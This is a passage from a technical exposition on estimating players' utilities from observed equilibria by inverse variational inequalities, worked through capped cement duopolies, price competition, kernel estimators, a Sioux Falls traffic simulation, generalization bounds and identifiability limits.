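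Some other estimators penalize both failures of complementarity and a second kind of error. Allen and colleagues use one from Ratliff and co-authors, which extends the approach of Keshavarz and colleagues by summing over the players. It has a complementarity residual and a stationarity residual, which measures how far each player's marginal utility is from balancing the multipliers on the constraints. In a market, the stationarity residual is in money per tonne and the complementarity residual is in money, so the analyst has to choose how to weight them. The estimator of Bertsimas and colleagues avoids this choice by requiring stationarity to hold exactly, which leaves a single error in units of utility.

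### The costs of the two cement firms

In the capped cement market, demand is s = 10, the price slope is b = 1, and the firms can produce at most 3 and 5 units. Suppose an analyst knows all this but not the costs, and observes the equilibrium (3, 1.5). At this profile

F(x̂; θ) = (c₁ − 2.5, c₂ − 4)

To put the capacity limits in standard form, we add the unused capacities w₁ and w₂, so that x₁ + w₁ = 3 and x₂ + w₂ = 5. The dual constraints are then y_i ≤ F_i and y_i ≤ 0. It is easier to work with λ_i = −y_i, which turns the conditions into

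λ_i ≥ 0, λ_i ≥ −F_i and F₁x̂₁ + F₂x̂₂ + 3λ₁ + 5λ₂ ≤ ε

Since −F_i is firm i's marginal profit, the smallest possible λ_i is what another unit of capacity would be worth to the firm at its current marginal profit. Substituting the observation gives

3(c₁ − 2.5 + λ₁) + 1.5(c₂ − 4) + 5λ₂ ≤ ε

With ε = 0, firm 2's two terms must add up to zero, and given the limits on λ₂ this happens only if c₂ = 4 and λ₂ = 0. For firm 1, λ₁ must equal 2.5 − c₁. Because λ₁ cannot be negative, the observation implies only that c₁ ≤ 2.5. It determines the sum of firm 1's cost and the value of an extra unit of capacity, but not each one separately. The true cost is 1 and the extra unit is worth 1.5. The zero-gradient condition gives a cost of 2.5 because it in effect assumes that λ₁ = 0.

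Data from a winter month can supply the missing information. If demand falls to s = 6, the equilibrium is (2.5, 0), with firm 1 below its limit and firm 2 shut down. The VI implies c₁ = 1 and c₂ ≥ 3.5. With both months in the data, the estimator returns the true costs, 1 and 4, with zero slack. Least squares on the zero-gradient equations would give 1.75 and 3.75, because it treats both corner outcomes as unconstrained choices.

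Now suppose the analyst observes (3, 2), where firm 2 produces half a unit too much. At the true costs F = (−1, 1), and the certificate is λ = (1, 0), or y = (−1, 0) in the original notation. It satisfies both sets of dual constraints, and the slack it needs is

(−1)·3 + 1·2 + 3·1 + 5·0 = 2

The slack cannot be smaller, since λ₁ must be at least 1 and λ₂ at least 0. The VI residual is therefore 2, although firm 2 could gain only 0.25 by switching to its best response.

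If (3, 2) were the only observation, the estimator could reduce the slack to zero by setting c₂ = 3 and c₁ to any value up to 2, so it would not return the true costs. A single mistaken output therefore leads to a wrong cost estimate unless other observations are inconsistent with it.

### Which utilities keep the problem easy

The difficulty of the estimation problem is determined by how F depends on θ. Its dependence on x hardly matters, since x̂_j is data.

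Suppose each utility is a weighted sum of known functions, U_i(x, s; θ) = θ₁φ_i1(x, s) + … + θ_Mφ_iM(x, s). Then F is also a weighted sum of known functions, and each of these is a known vector at an observed profile, so both constraints are linear in the unknowns. If the feasible sets have linear constraints and the norm is the sum or the maximum of the slacks, the estimator is a linear program. If the feasible sets involve second-order cones, it is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers also handle well. Chan and colleagues give a similar rule for a single decision maker. Under a Slater condition, the inverse of a conic problem with known constraints is convex if the gradient of the objective is affine in the unknowns.

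The functions φ can be arbitrarily complicated in x. If firm 2's cost also contained a term g·x₂³, computing an equilibrium would mean solving nonlinear equations, but in the inverse problem the term would add 6.75g to firm 2's marginal cost at an observed output of 1.5. Feik and colleagues simulate a market of 20 firms selling in seven places, with unknown demand levels, price slopes for each firm and place, and both linear and quadratic costs. All of these parameters enter the utilities linearly. The analyst still has to keep the fitted utilities concave. In the example, requiring b ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0 would be enough, and the program would still be linear.

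The problem becomes harder if a parameter appears in an exponent. Suppose the price were s·(x₁ + x₂)^(−η), with η unknown. The costs would still enter linearly, but η would not. With only one such parameter, an analyst could try a range of values for η and solve a linear program for each.

Unknown constraints also make estimation harder. If the analyst did not know firm 1's capacity q, the term 3λ₁ would become qλ₁, a product of two unknowns. Chan and colleagues describe the same kind of product in inverse linear programs, where binary variables can replace it, but the problem then becomes a mixed-integer program. Missing actions also create products of unknowns, because the unobserved part of x̂_j multiplies θ.

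Bertsimas and colleagues discuss an alternative that can handle missing actions. It finds the smallest changes to the data that would make every observation an exact equilibrium. It gives the same answers as certain structural estimators if the analyst adds the constraints that structural economists use and all equilibria lie in the interior of their feasible sets. But the corrected actions are unknown, so the analyst has to evaluate F at an unknown point. For the cement firms, the correction to each firm's output would multiply b. The resulting problem is generally non-convex and much harder to solve.

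### Price competition with a cap

Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate the role of functional form with two firms that compete by setting prices p₁ and p₂. A regulator caps both prices at p̄. Firm i sells D_i(p₁, p₂, ξ; θ_i) units, where ξ is an economic indicator such as GDP, and it maximizes its revenue p_iD_i. If firm i raises its price slightly, its revenue changes at the rate

M_i = D_i + p_i · ∂D_i/∂p_i

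so F_i = −M_i. Prices lie between zero and a cap, just as the cement firms' outputs do, and the certificate has the same form:

λ_i ≥ 0, λ_i ≥ M_i and (p̄λ₁ − p₁M₁) + (p̄λ₂ − p₂M₂) ≤ ε

The best λ_i is M_i when M_i is positive and zero otherwise. A firm that could earn more by raising its price therefore adds (p̄ − p_i)M_i to the slack, which is zero if the firm is already at the cap, however large M_i is. A firm that could earn more by lowering its price adds p_i|M_i|.

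If demand is linear, with D_i = θ_i0 + θ_i1p₁ + θ_i2p₂ + θ_i3ξ, then M_i is linear in θ and the estimator is a linear program. For example, if each firm's demand is 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, both firms would charge about 6.67 without a cap, so they both charge 6 when the cap is 6. An analyst who knows the slopes but not the intercept θ_i0 would find that M_i = θ_i0 − 9 at the observed prices, and the VI implies that the intercept is at least 9. Setting M_i to zero would give an intercept of exactly 9, which is below the true value of 10.

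Economists often prefer logit demand, in which buyers choose among the products with probabilities that depend on prices. Write v_i = θ_i0 + θ_i1p_i + θ_i3ξ for the appeal of product i. Then

D_i = exp(v_i) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + θ₀₀)

where θ₀₀ reflects the appeal of buying neither product. Differentiating gives

M_i = D_i · [1 + θ_i1p_i(1 − D_i)]

The unknown parameters now sit inside exponentials and also multiply them, so the problem is non-convex.

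An example with a single seller shows the consequence. Suppose the seller faces no cap and charges a price of 1, that θ₀₀ = 1, and that the appeal of its product is a − kp. Its price is optimal if k = 1 + exp(a − k). The pairs k = 2, a = 2 and k ≈ 3.72, a ≈ 4.72 both satisfy this equation, but their average, k ≈ 2.86 and a ≈ 3.36, does not, since the right-hand side is then about 2.65. The estimation problem is therefore not convex, because the average of two exact fits would then also be an exact fit, and a solver can stop at a local optimum without finding the best fit.

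One solution is to choose a formula for M_i instead of D_i. The analyst can write marginal revenue as a weighted sum of known functions of the prices, estimate the weights with a linear program, and recover demand from the result. Revenue is zero at a price of zero, so integrating M_i from zero to p_i gives revenue, and dividing by p_i gives demand. Bertsimas and colleagues tried this on 250 simulated pairs of equilibrium prices, using the correct formula with unknown weights, and recovered the true marginal revenue functions exactly. They call the result unsurprising. The data contained no noise, and as a normalization they set each fitted function equal to the true one at the lowest observed price.

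### Choosing a norm for the slacks

When no θ fits every observation, the estimate depends on how the analyst combines the slacks. Suppose the cement data cover three months with s = 10. Two months show the correct equilibrium (3, 1.5), and one shows the mistaken profile (3, 2). Firm 1's cost is known to be 1, so it adds nothing to the slacks. For c₂ between 3 and 4, the required slack is 3.5(4 − c₂) for each correct month and 2(c₂ − 3) for the mistaken month.

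| What the analyst minimizes | Estimate of c₂ | Slacks in the three months |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the slacks | 4 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.86 | 0.49, 0.49, 1.72 |
| Largest slack | 3.64 | 1.27, 1.27, 1.27 |

Minimizing the sum of the slacks assigns the whole misfit to the mistaken month and recovers the true cost. Minimizing the largest slack gives an estimate that depends only on the worst observations, so adding another hundred correct months would leave it at 3.64. It can still be the right choice if an analyst wants a bound that holds for every observation, and Bertsimas and colleagues use it for one of their guarantees about new data. Both objectives keep a linear program linear, while the Euclidean norm in the second row requires a second-order cone program.

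The sum does not always give the estimate that most months support. With one month of each kind, it would still give 4, because the correct month's slack changes by 3.5 for each unit of cost and the mistaken month's by only 2. These weights are firm 2's unused capacity in the correct month and its output in the mistaken one. If its capacity were 3 instead of 5, the first weight would fall to 1.5 and the estimate to 3, even though the limit affects neither observed output. An analyst should therefore be wary of filling in a generous upper limit just because the method requires one.

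Slacks are also in units of utility, so months with more money at stake tend to count for more. With a single player and a linear objective, the VI residual is exactly the utility the player lost by not choosing the best action, as *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) notes in its comparison of loss functions. For that case, *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) offers both absolute and relative versions of the error. In a game, an analyst could similarly divide each month's slack by the firms' revenue that month. Revenue is known, so the program stays linear.

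### Data from several equilibria

The estimator checks each observation separately and never computes an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter if the game has more than one. In the earlier cement example, F_i = 2x_i + 3x_j − 10 + c_i, both costs are 1, and there are three equilibria. Suppose the firms play (4.5, 0), (0, 4.5) and (1.8, 1.8) in three months with the same demand. The first month implies c₁ = 1, the second implies c₂ = 1, and the third is consistent with both. All three slacks are zero at the true costs.

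Other methods can fail badly on the same data. A method that predicts a single equilibrium and compares it with the observations would count at least two of the months as errors, even at the true costs. Averaging the months first would be worse, because the average profile, (2.1, 2.1), is not an equilibrium at the true costs and would be one only if both firms had a cost of −0.5.

In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) use a different estimator, which treats the inverse problem as a contest between two imaginary opponents. The first chooses parameters to minimize the players' gains from deviating, and the second chooses each player's most profitable deviation. If each player's gain is convex in the parameters and each player's utility is concave in their own actions, an algorithm can solve this contest in polynomial time. Goktas and colleagues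 also observe that the set of parameters that explain an equilibrium can be convex even when the set of equilibria is not. For example, the cement firms' three equilibria are isolated points, but the costs that explain (4.5, 0) are c₁ = 1 and any c₂ of at least −3.5. These costs form a half-line, which is convex. For such games, recovering the costs from an equilibrium can be easier than finding all the equilibria from the costs.

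## Estimation without a fixed functional form, and guarantees on new data

The linear programs of the last section require a formula for each utility before they can estimate its parameters, but an analyst may have no reason beyond convenience to assume, for example, that price falls in a straight line. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also give a nonparametric estimator, which searches a very large class of functions for a pseudo-gradient F that fits the data. Many functions in that class make every observation an exact equilibrium, just as many curves pass through the same five points, so the estimator picks the smoothest of them.

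### Kernels and smoothness

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−c‖x − y‖²)

equals 1 when the points coincide and falls toward zero as they move apart, faster if c is large. If we hold one argument fixed at a point z, we get a function of the other, k_z(x) = k(z, x), which in the Gaussian case is a bump centred on z. Adding bumps with different centres z_j and weights α_j gives a new function

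f(x) = α₁k(z₁, x) + α₂k(z₂, x) + …

and with enough bumps such a sum can come close to any continuous function on a bounded region. The squared norm of f is

‖f‖² = Σ_j Σ_l α_j α_l k(z_j, z_l)

A symmetric function k qualifies as a kernel if this double sum is never negative, whatever the centres and weights.

The norm measures roughness. Suppose c = 1 and f must equal 1 at one point and −1 at another. If the points are 2 apart, the smallest squared norm f can have is about 2. If they are 0.1 apart, it is about 201, because f must drop from 1 to −1 over a short distance. A function that equals 1 at both of the nearby points can have a squared norm of about 1.

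Other kernels penalize other kinds of roughness. The linear kernel xᵀy produces the linear functions wᵀx, whose norm is the length of w, so it penalizes steep functions. The polynomial kernel (c + xᵀy)^d produces polynomials of degree up to d and penalizes large coefficients.

Applying the double sum to two functions, with the weights of one and the weights of the other, defines an inner product ⟨f, g⟩. Its most useful feature is that

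⟨k_z, f⟩ = Σ_j α_j k(z, z_j) = f(z)

so the inner product of f with the bump at z is simply the value of f at z. Mathematicians call this the reproducing property. They call the full class of functions, which also includes the limits of such sums, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

### The smoothest function that fits

The nonparametric estimator keeps the certificate from the parametric one and replaces the search over θ with a search over functions:

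minimize Σ_i ‖F_i‖² over F, y₁, …, y_N and ε
subject to A_jᵀy_j ≤ F(x̂_j) and F(x̂_j)ᵀx̂_j − b_jᵀy_j ≤ ε_j for every j
‖ε‖ ≤ κ
(1/N) Σ_j F(x̂_j)ᵀx̂_j = 1

Here F_i is the i-th component of F, and the analyst chooses κ, the total slack allowed. A smaller κ brings the observations closer to equilibrium but makes F rougher. In practice, Bertsimas and colleagues drop this limit and minimize Σ_i ‖F_i‖² + λ‖ε‖ instead. They choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to most of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held out.

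The last constraint is a normalization that excludes F = 0. It suits road traffic, where F(x̂)ᵀx̂ is the total time drivers spend and is always positive, but not the cement firms. Each firm may produce nothing, so we can set x = 0 in the definition of an ε-approximate equilibrium, which gives F(x̂)ᵀx̂ ≤ ε. The average of F(x̂)ᵀx̂ can then equal 1 only if the average slack is at least 1, even when the observed outputs are exact equilibria. For such games, the analyst should instead fix the value of F at a chosen point, as Bertsimas and colleagues do in their price-competition experiments.

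A search over infinitely many functions sounds hopeless, but the best F is always a sum of N bumps, one centred on each observation. To see why, take any F_i that satisfies the constraints and split it into G + H, where G is a weighted sum of the bumps at the observations and H is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, H(x̂_j) = ⟨k_x̂j, H⟩ = 0 for every j. G therefore has the same values as F_i at the observations, and the constraints depend on nothing else. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖F_i‖² = ‖G‖² + ‖H‖², so discarding H never raises the objective. Repeating this for each component gives

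F_i(x) = α_i1 k(x̂₁, x) + … + α_iN k(x̂_N, x)

Statisticians call this kind of result a representer theorem. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard version, for a single function and any loss that depends only on the function's values at the data points. Theorem 4 of Bertsimas and colleagues extends it to several functions and to constraints.

The unknowns are now the weights α_ij. The values of F at the observations are linear in these weights, and the squared norm is convex and quadratic in them, so the estimator is a convex quadratic program when the feasible sets have linear constraints. For two cement firms and ten years of monthly data, the program has 240 weights, plus the dual variables and slacks. The kernel can take the context s as an input along with the actions.

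The choice of kernel still matters a great deal. Take the earlier example of 10,000 cars and two roads, and suppose the analyst knows that the second road takes 16 minutes on a normal day and 18 during roadworks. The time on the first road is an unknown function g of the traffic on it, in thousands of cars. The counts show 6,000 cars on the first road on a normal day and 8,000 during roadworks. Both roads are in use each time, so zero slack requires g(6) = 16 and g(8) = 18. With the kernel 1 + xy, which produces straight lines, the only candidate is the true function, g(x) = 10 + x. With a Gaussian kernel and c = 0.1, the smoothest fit is

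g(x) = 7.14·k(6, x) + 13.21·k(8, x)

It also explains both days exactly. But it predicts that the road would take 10.3 minutes with all 10,000 cars on it, when the true figure is 20, because Gaussian bumps fade to zero away from the data.

One remedy is to write F = F₀ + G, where F₀ is the analyst's best prior guess, and to penalize only the norm of G. With a Gaussian kernel, the fit then approaches F₀ far from the data. F₀ can contain unknown parameters. For example, an analyst of the cement market could keep the straight-line price and constant costs but let the level of demand be an unknown smooth function of the temperature. The representer theorem still holds, because the constraints depend on G only through its values at the observations.

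### Slopes, utilities and monotonicity

The proof fails if the constraints involve slopes of the unknown function. Marginal revenue in the price-competition example depends on the slope of demand, so an analyst who represents demand with a kernel needs that slope at the observed prices. The discarded part H is zero at those prices, but its slope may not be, so discarding H could violate a constraint. Bertsimas and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

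If the kernel is smooth enough, the slope of f at z is also an inner product, between f and the derivative of the bump at z. According to *General reproducing properties in RKHS with application to derivative and integral operators* (2025), it is enough that the kernel's cross derivative exists and is continuous where its two arguments coincide. An analyst can then let G contain the derivatives of the bumps as well as the bumps. H then has zero slope as well as zero value at the observations, and the rest of the proof still holds. *Graph topology inference with derivative-reproducing property in RKHS* (2021) derives a solution of this form for a different estimation problem, and *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints* (2025) traces its own version to a 2008 theorem by Zhou. Marginal revenue at an observed price is linear in the weights of such a sum, so demand estimation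 would remain a convex quadratic program.

When a player chooses more than one number, the fitted F may not match any utility function, because the estimator fits each component of F separately. Suppose firm 1 runs two plants with outputs q₁ and q₂, and the fitted marginal profits are 10 − 2q₂ at the first plant and 10 − q₁ at the second. Starting from zero, raising q₁ to 1 and then q₂ to 1 would add 10 + 9 = 19 to the firm's profit, while the opposite order would add 10 + 8 = 18. A profit function would give the same total in either order, so no profit function has these slopes. The fitted F still defines a VI and can predict behavior, but it doesn't describe any player's utility. The analyst could avoid this by representing the utility U_i with a kernel and computing F_i from its slopes, which requires the derivative version of the theorem. The problem doesn't arise if each player chooses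 a single number, because the analyst can then integrate −F_i to get a utility.

This utility is concave only if F_i never falls as x_i rises, which smoothness does not ensure. In one price-competition experiment, the kernel estimate was not monotone and the fitted game had several equilibria. Bertsimas and colleagues could not say which one to use as the prediction.

Later work offers ways to enforce monotonicity. Cui and colleagues build it into a parametric estimator with semidefinite programming, which handles constraints on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A kernel estimate must satisfy the constraint at infinitely many points, but the usual representer theorems allow only finitely many. *Handling Hard Affine SDP Shape Constraints in RKHSs* (2021) replaces the infinite set of constraints with a finite, somewhat stricter set. Its method covers eigenvalue constraints on the derivatives of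 a fitted function, which can express strong monotonicity.

An analyst can also use a kernel only to model how the objective depends on the context. Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, do this for a single decision maker who minimizes uᵀQu + 2f(s)ᵀu, where u is the decision, s is the context, Q is an unknown matrix and f is an unknown function. They require every eigenvalue of Q to be at least 1, which makes the objective strongly convex in u for any f. Because they model the objective directly, the gradient they estimate always comes from an actual objective function. However, the objective must be quadratic in u. Kernel methods can also need a lot of memory on large datasets. Their exact program needed up to 256 gigabytes for 20,000 observations, so they developed an algorithm that updates the variables for a few observations at a time.

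### A test on simulated traffic

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the kernel estimator on a standard model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. Drivers travel between every pair of junctions. The time to travel link a is

c_a(x_a) = t_a · g(x_a/m_a)

where x_a is the traffic on the link, t_a is the travel time when it is empty and m_a is its nominal capacity, which traffic can exceed. The analyst knows t_a and m_a for every link and has to estimate g, which all the links share. The true function in the simulation was g(r) = 1 + 0.15r⁴, a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads that traffic engineers use widely. It makes a link at capacity 15% slower than an empty one, and a link at twice its capacity 3.4 times as slow.

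To create each of 40 observations, they raised the demand for every trip by a random amount between 0 and 10%, computed the equilibrium traffic, and then raised the traffic on every link by another random 0 to 10%. They used half of the observations to tune the kernel and the other half for the final fit. The estimator also required g not to decrease between selected traffic levels. Polynomials of degree 3, 4, 5 and 6 were all close to the true curve, and they chose the cubic for further tests, although the true curve is a quartic.

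On 500 new cases, the mean residual was 6.5% of the lowest possible total travel cost, and the mean error in predicted traffic was about 5.5%. Most of both errors probably comes from the noise in the simulation. If the new cases had the same 0 to 10% noise on each link, even a perfect prediction of the equilibrium from the true g would miss the recorded traffic by about 5.5%. The noise also adds about 5% to the traffic that the trips require, so the true g would still leave a residual of about 5% or more. The cubic therefore predicts about as well as the true function would.

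The test was favorable to the method in other ways. Because all links share one curve, each observation gives 76 readings of it, at many different levels of congestion. The analyst also knew the demand for every trip, which is rare in a real city. Demand never rose by more than 10%, so the test doesn't show how the cubic would perform on a much busier network.

The program was large even though the network was small. The network has 552 ordered pairs of junctions, and the certificate needs 24 dual variables for each pair, so 20 observations require about 265,000 dual variables. For any fixed g, however, the problem splits into separate shortest-path problems, which are quick to solve.

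### How often a new observation will fit worse

A flexible model can fit its training data closely and still predict new data poorly. Bertsimas and colleagues prove several guarantees against this, assuming that past and new observations are independent draws from the same probability distribution. They do not assume that the players actually play an equilibrium, or that the true utilities belong to the fitted class. But monthly observations are seldom independent, since a slump in construction can last for years. A new tax on cement would also change the distribution, so the guarantees don't cover the policy forecasts that motivate much of this work.

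Theorem 6 applies to the parametric estimator that minimizes the largest slack, provided the problem is convex in θ. It concerns how often a new observation will have a residual above z_N, the largest residual in the training data.

Averaged over possible datasets, the chance that a new observation has a larger residual than all N observations used to fit the model is at most (dim θ + 1)/(N + 1). To see why, suppose we fit the model to all N + 1 observations. The unknowns are the parameters and the largest residual, so there are dim θ + 1 of them. A convex program with d unknowns has at most d constraints whose removal would change the optimum. The new observation's residual exceeds the largest residual of a model fitted to the other N only if its constraint is one of these, and each of the N + 1 observations is equally likely to be the new one. For 100 months of cement data and three parameters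 (b, c₁ and c₂), the bound is 4/101, or about 4%.

This is an average over all the samples the analyst might have drawn, and some samples are unlucky. Theorem 6 limits how often that happens. For any α between 0 and 1, let

β(α) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ(1 − α)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to dim θ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is the probability of at most dim θ successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability α. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β(α) over the training sample,

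P(residual of a new observation ≤ z_N) ≥ 1 − α

For the cement firms, with N = 100 and α = 0.1, β(α) is about 0.008. So in all but about 0.8% of samples, at least 90% of new months will have a residual no larger than the largest one in the training data. With 1,000 months of data, the same kind of guarantee would cover 99% of new months and fail for 1% of samples.

The theorem comes from the scenario approach to optimization under uncertainty. As *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) explains, this approach imposes an uncertain constraint only for a random sample of cases and then bounds the probability that the solution violates it in a new case. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) likewise separates the random sample that determines the solution from the further random draw that determines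 whether that solution satisfies the constraint.

The guarantee weakens quickly as parameters are added. With ten unknowns instead of three, β(0.1) rises from 0.008 to 0.58. Once there are as many parameters as observations, it equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The kernel estimator has at least one weight for every observation, so Theorem 6 never gives it a guarantee. For parametric models with many terms, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the absolute parameter values, which tends to set many of them to zero. If the analyst chooses the size of the penalty by cross-validation, the final fit has to use fresh data, because the theorem does not account for tuning on the same observations.

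### The average residual on new data

Theorem 7 also covers the kernel estimator. Its guarantee concerns the average residual and depends on the richness of the class of functions, not the number of parameters. Richness is measured by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the residuals of the best-matching function in the class can follow random plus or minus signs attached to the observations. If some function can follow these signs closely, a good fit to the training data is little evidence of a good fit to new data. Limiting the norm of F prevents this by keeping F smooth, so that it cannot switch back and forth between neighboring points.

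Let z_N now be the average training residual, and let B be an upper limit on the residual that any function in the class can have at any feasible point. In its simplest form, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample,

expected residual of a new observation ≤ z_N + (B/√N) · (4 + 2√(2 log(2/β)))

The excess over the training residual shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. For β = 0.1, the excess is about 8.9B/√N.

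The √B in the last term of the preprint's formula should be B, because multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies every residual by ten but √B by only about three. The proof also has a gap, because it applies a bound that holds for a single function to the best match in the whole class. The 1/√N rate still holds, with different constants, for kernel functions of bounded norm and for weighted sums with bounded weights. It does not hold with the same constants for every parametric family. For example, sin(θx) has only one parameter, but it can follow almost any pattern of signs if θ can be large.

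The preprint also claims that, with enough data, almost every new residual will be at most slightly above z_N. This is wrong because the bound applies only to the average residual. If half of all months have a residual of 0 and half have a residual of 2, the average is 1, but half of the new months will still have a residual of 2 however many months the analyst has seen. By Markov's inequality, the bound on the average does imply the weaker result that at most a tenth of new observations can have a residual more than ten times the bound.

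Even in its corrected form, the theorem is of little practical use with small samples. With 20 observations, the excess is about 2B, twice the largest possible residual. It is 0.8B with 120 observations and falls to a tenth of B only with about 8,000. For Sioux Falls, Bertsimas and colleagues report a theoretical limit of 9.73 × 10⁵ on the residuals of 90% of new cases, but their formula cannot produce a number that low from 20 observations. The limit they measured on the 500 new cases was 7.78 × 10⁵, so the cross-validation estimate of 6.24 × 10⁵ was somewhat too low. They advise using cross-validation when it is computationally feasible, because bounds of this type are often loose in small samples.

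### From residuals to predictions

A forecaster cares about the distance between predicted and actual behavior. When F is strongly monotone, Theorem 8 bounds this distance by combining the previous two theorems with the earlier inequality ‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ √(ε/μ). Here x̂ is a new observation, x* is the equilibrium the fitted model predicts for it, and μ is the strong monotonicity constant of the fitted F.

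If the analyst minimizes the largest residual, Theorem 6 implies that, with probability at least 1 − β(α) over the sample,

P(‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ √(z_N/μ)) ≥ 1 − α

The preprint omits α from this statement, so the bound appears to hold for every new observation. But the proof relies on Theorem 6, which allows a fraction α of new observations to exceed z_N, so the statement needs the same exception. If the analyst minimizes the average residual instead, the expected squared distance is at most the bound from Theorem 7 divided by μ.

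In the earlier example with two correct months and one mistaken one, minimizing the largest slack gave a cost estimate of 3.64 for firm 2 and a slack of 1.27 in every month. Since μ = 1, each observation must lie within √1.27, or about 1.13, of the predicted equilibrium. The fitted model predicts an output of 1.68 for firm 2, while the observed outputs were 1.5 and 2, so the actual errors were 0.18 and 0.32.

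All of these guarantees are relative to the training residual. If the firms in fact run a cartel, or choose their outputs by habit, z_N may be large, and the theorems then guarantee only that the model will fit new data about as badly as it fit the training data. In the capped cement market, no two feasible profiles are more than 5.83 apart, so with μ = 1 the bound on the prediction error is uninformative once z_N reaches 34. A preference for smooth functions can loosen the bound further, because a flatter F tends to have a smaller μ.

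A small residual on new data does not show that the estimated utilities are correct, either. An estimator can satisfy Theorem 7 and still converge to the wrong parameters, and *Inverse Equilibrium Analysis of Oligopolistic Electricity Markets* warns that inverse equilibrium estimates are generally inconsistent in this sense. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also obtains a 1/√N rate, for a game where players choose better actions more often but not always. Its rate is for the distance between the estimated and the true set of payoffs that fit the behavior, which Theorem 7 does not bound.

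## What the data leave undetermined, and how one estimate is chosen

Many different utilities may fit the observations, even if the players always play an exact equilibrium and the analyst records it without error. The compatible set consists of every θ under which all the observations are equilibria. If the utilities are linear in θ, so is each inequality F(x̂_j; θ)ᵀ(x − x̂_j) ≥ 0, and the compatible set is a convex cone with its tip at θ = 0. Along with any θ, the cone contains every positive multiple of θ, so at best the analyst can narrow it to a single ray.

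### What exact equilibria cannot fix

Multiplying a player's utility by a positive number changes none of that player's choices, so the data cannot determine the scale of utility. This problem did not show in the profit formula for the cement firms because demand s had a coefficient of 1. If the analyst had to estimate that coefficient too, as in x_i[a·s − b(x₁ + x₂)] − c_i x_i, the values (a, b, c₁, c₂) = (1, 1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 8) would lead to the same equilibria. The analyst could determine the scale from cement prices in euros, but not from outputs alone. When the players have no parameters in common, each player's utility has its own unknown scale, so adding utilities across players has no clear meaning.

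We also cannot recover from equilibria any part of a player's utility that does not depend on that player's own action, because that part disappears when we differentiate to get F. Suppose dust from firm 1's kiln damages firm 2's machinery, at a cost to firm 2 of g for each unit that firm 1 produces. Firm 2 cannot reduce this damage by changing its own output, so the equilibria are the same for every g. But g matters to a regulator deciding whether to lift a cap of 3 on firm 1's output. With s = 10 and the original costs, lifting the cap moves the equilibrium from (3, 1.5) to (4, 1) and raises total profit from 15.75 to 17 if g = 0. If g = 2, total profit falls from 9.75 to 9. A fitted model could therefore predict both equilibria perfectly and still lead the regulator to the wrong decision. Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility equals profit or revenue as they have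 defined it, an assumption that equilibrium data cannot test.

When a constraint binds, the data only bound a player's marginal utility, as they did for the cost of the capped cement firm. The same is true of the unused road in the earlier traffic example. All 10,000 cars took the first road, which then took 20 minutes, so we know only that the second road takes at least 20 minutes. Suppose the city introduces a toll on the first road that drivers dislike as much as three extra minutes. Nobody switches if the second road takes 25 minutes, but 2,000 cars do if it takes 21.

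Finally, an equilibrium gives only local information. In a single month with s = 10 and outputs (4, 1), both marginal profits must be zero, which gives

c₁ = 10 − 9b and c₂ = 10 − 6b

The true values b = 1, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4 satisfy these equations, but so do b = 0.5, c₁ = 5.5 and c₂ = 7. If demand s rises to 16, the true model predicts outputs of 6 and 3, and the other model predicts 8 and 5. Observing a month with s = 16 would therefore determine b.

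It would not settle the form of the utilities, however many months the analyst adds. In every month when both firms produce below capacity, the true model implies x₁ − x₂ = 3, because demand shifts both firms equally. The data therefore never show what firm 1 does when the difference is not 3. We can add any multiple of x₁ − x₂ − 3 to F₁ without affecting the fit. Adding it once turns F₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − s + 1 into

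F₁ = 3x₁ − s − 2

Under this formula, firm 1 ignores firm 2, as if the two sold in separate markets. Both formulas fit all these months exactly. But if firm 2's plant closed when s = 10, the true model predicts firm 1 would raise its output from 4 to 4.5, while the rival formula predicts it would stay at 4. To tell the formulas apart, the analyst needs something that shifts only one firm, such as a change in firm 2's fuel costs.

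### Normalizations

The compatible set always contains θ = 0, because every slack is then zero, and a normalization has to exclude it.

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) excludes θ = 0 by requiring θ to have length 1. This still allows every direction of θ, because every ray from zero contains exactly one vector of length 1. However, the constraint is not convex, since the average of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. Feik and colleagues instead suggest requiring the parameters to be non-negative and sum to 1. This keeps a linear program linear, but the analyst has to know the sign of every parameter in advance. A third option is to set one parameter to 1. If that parameter is the weight on money, the others are easy to interpret because they are in money terms. The analyst has to be sure that the true value of the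 parameter set to 1 is positive.

In a game, the analyst may need a separate normalization for each player. If the firms have separate parameters, each of these three constraints may still allow the estimator to set every parameter of firm 2 to zero, which trivially explains firm 2's behavior. For two firms that compete on price, one version of Cui and colleagues' method sets both cross-price coefficients to 1, which fixes the scale of each firm's revenue.

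When the compatible set is a single ray, the normalization affects only the length of the estimate. With noisy data, it can also affect the direction.

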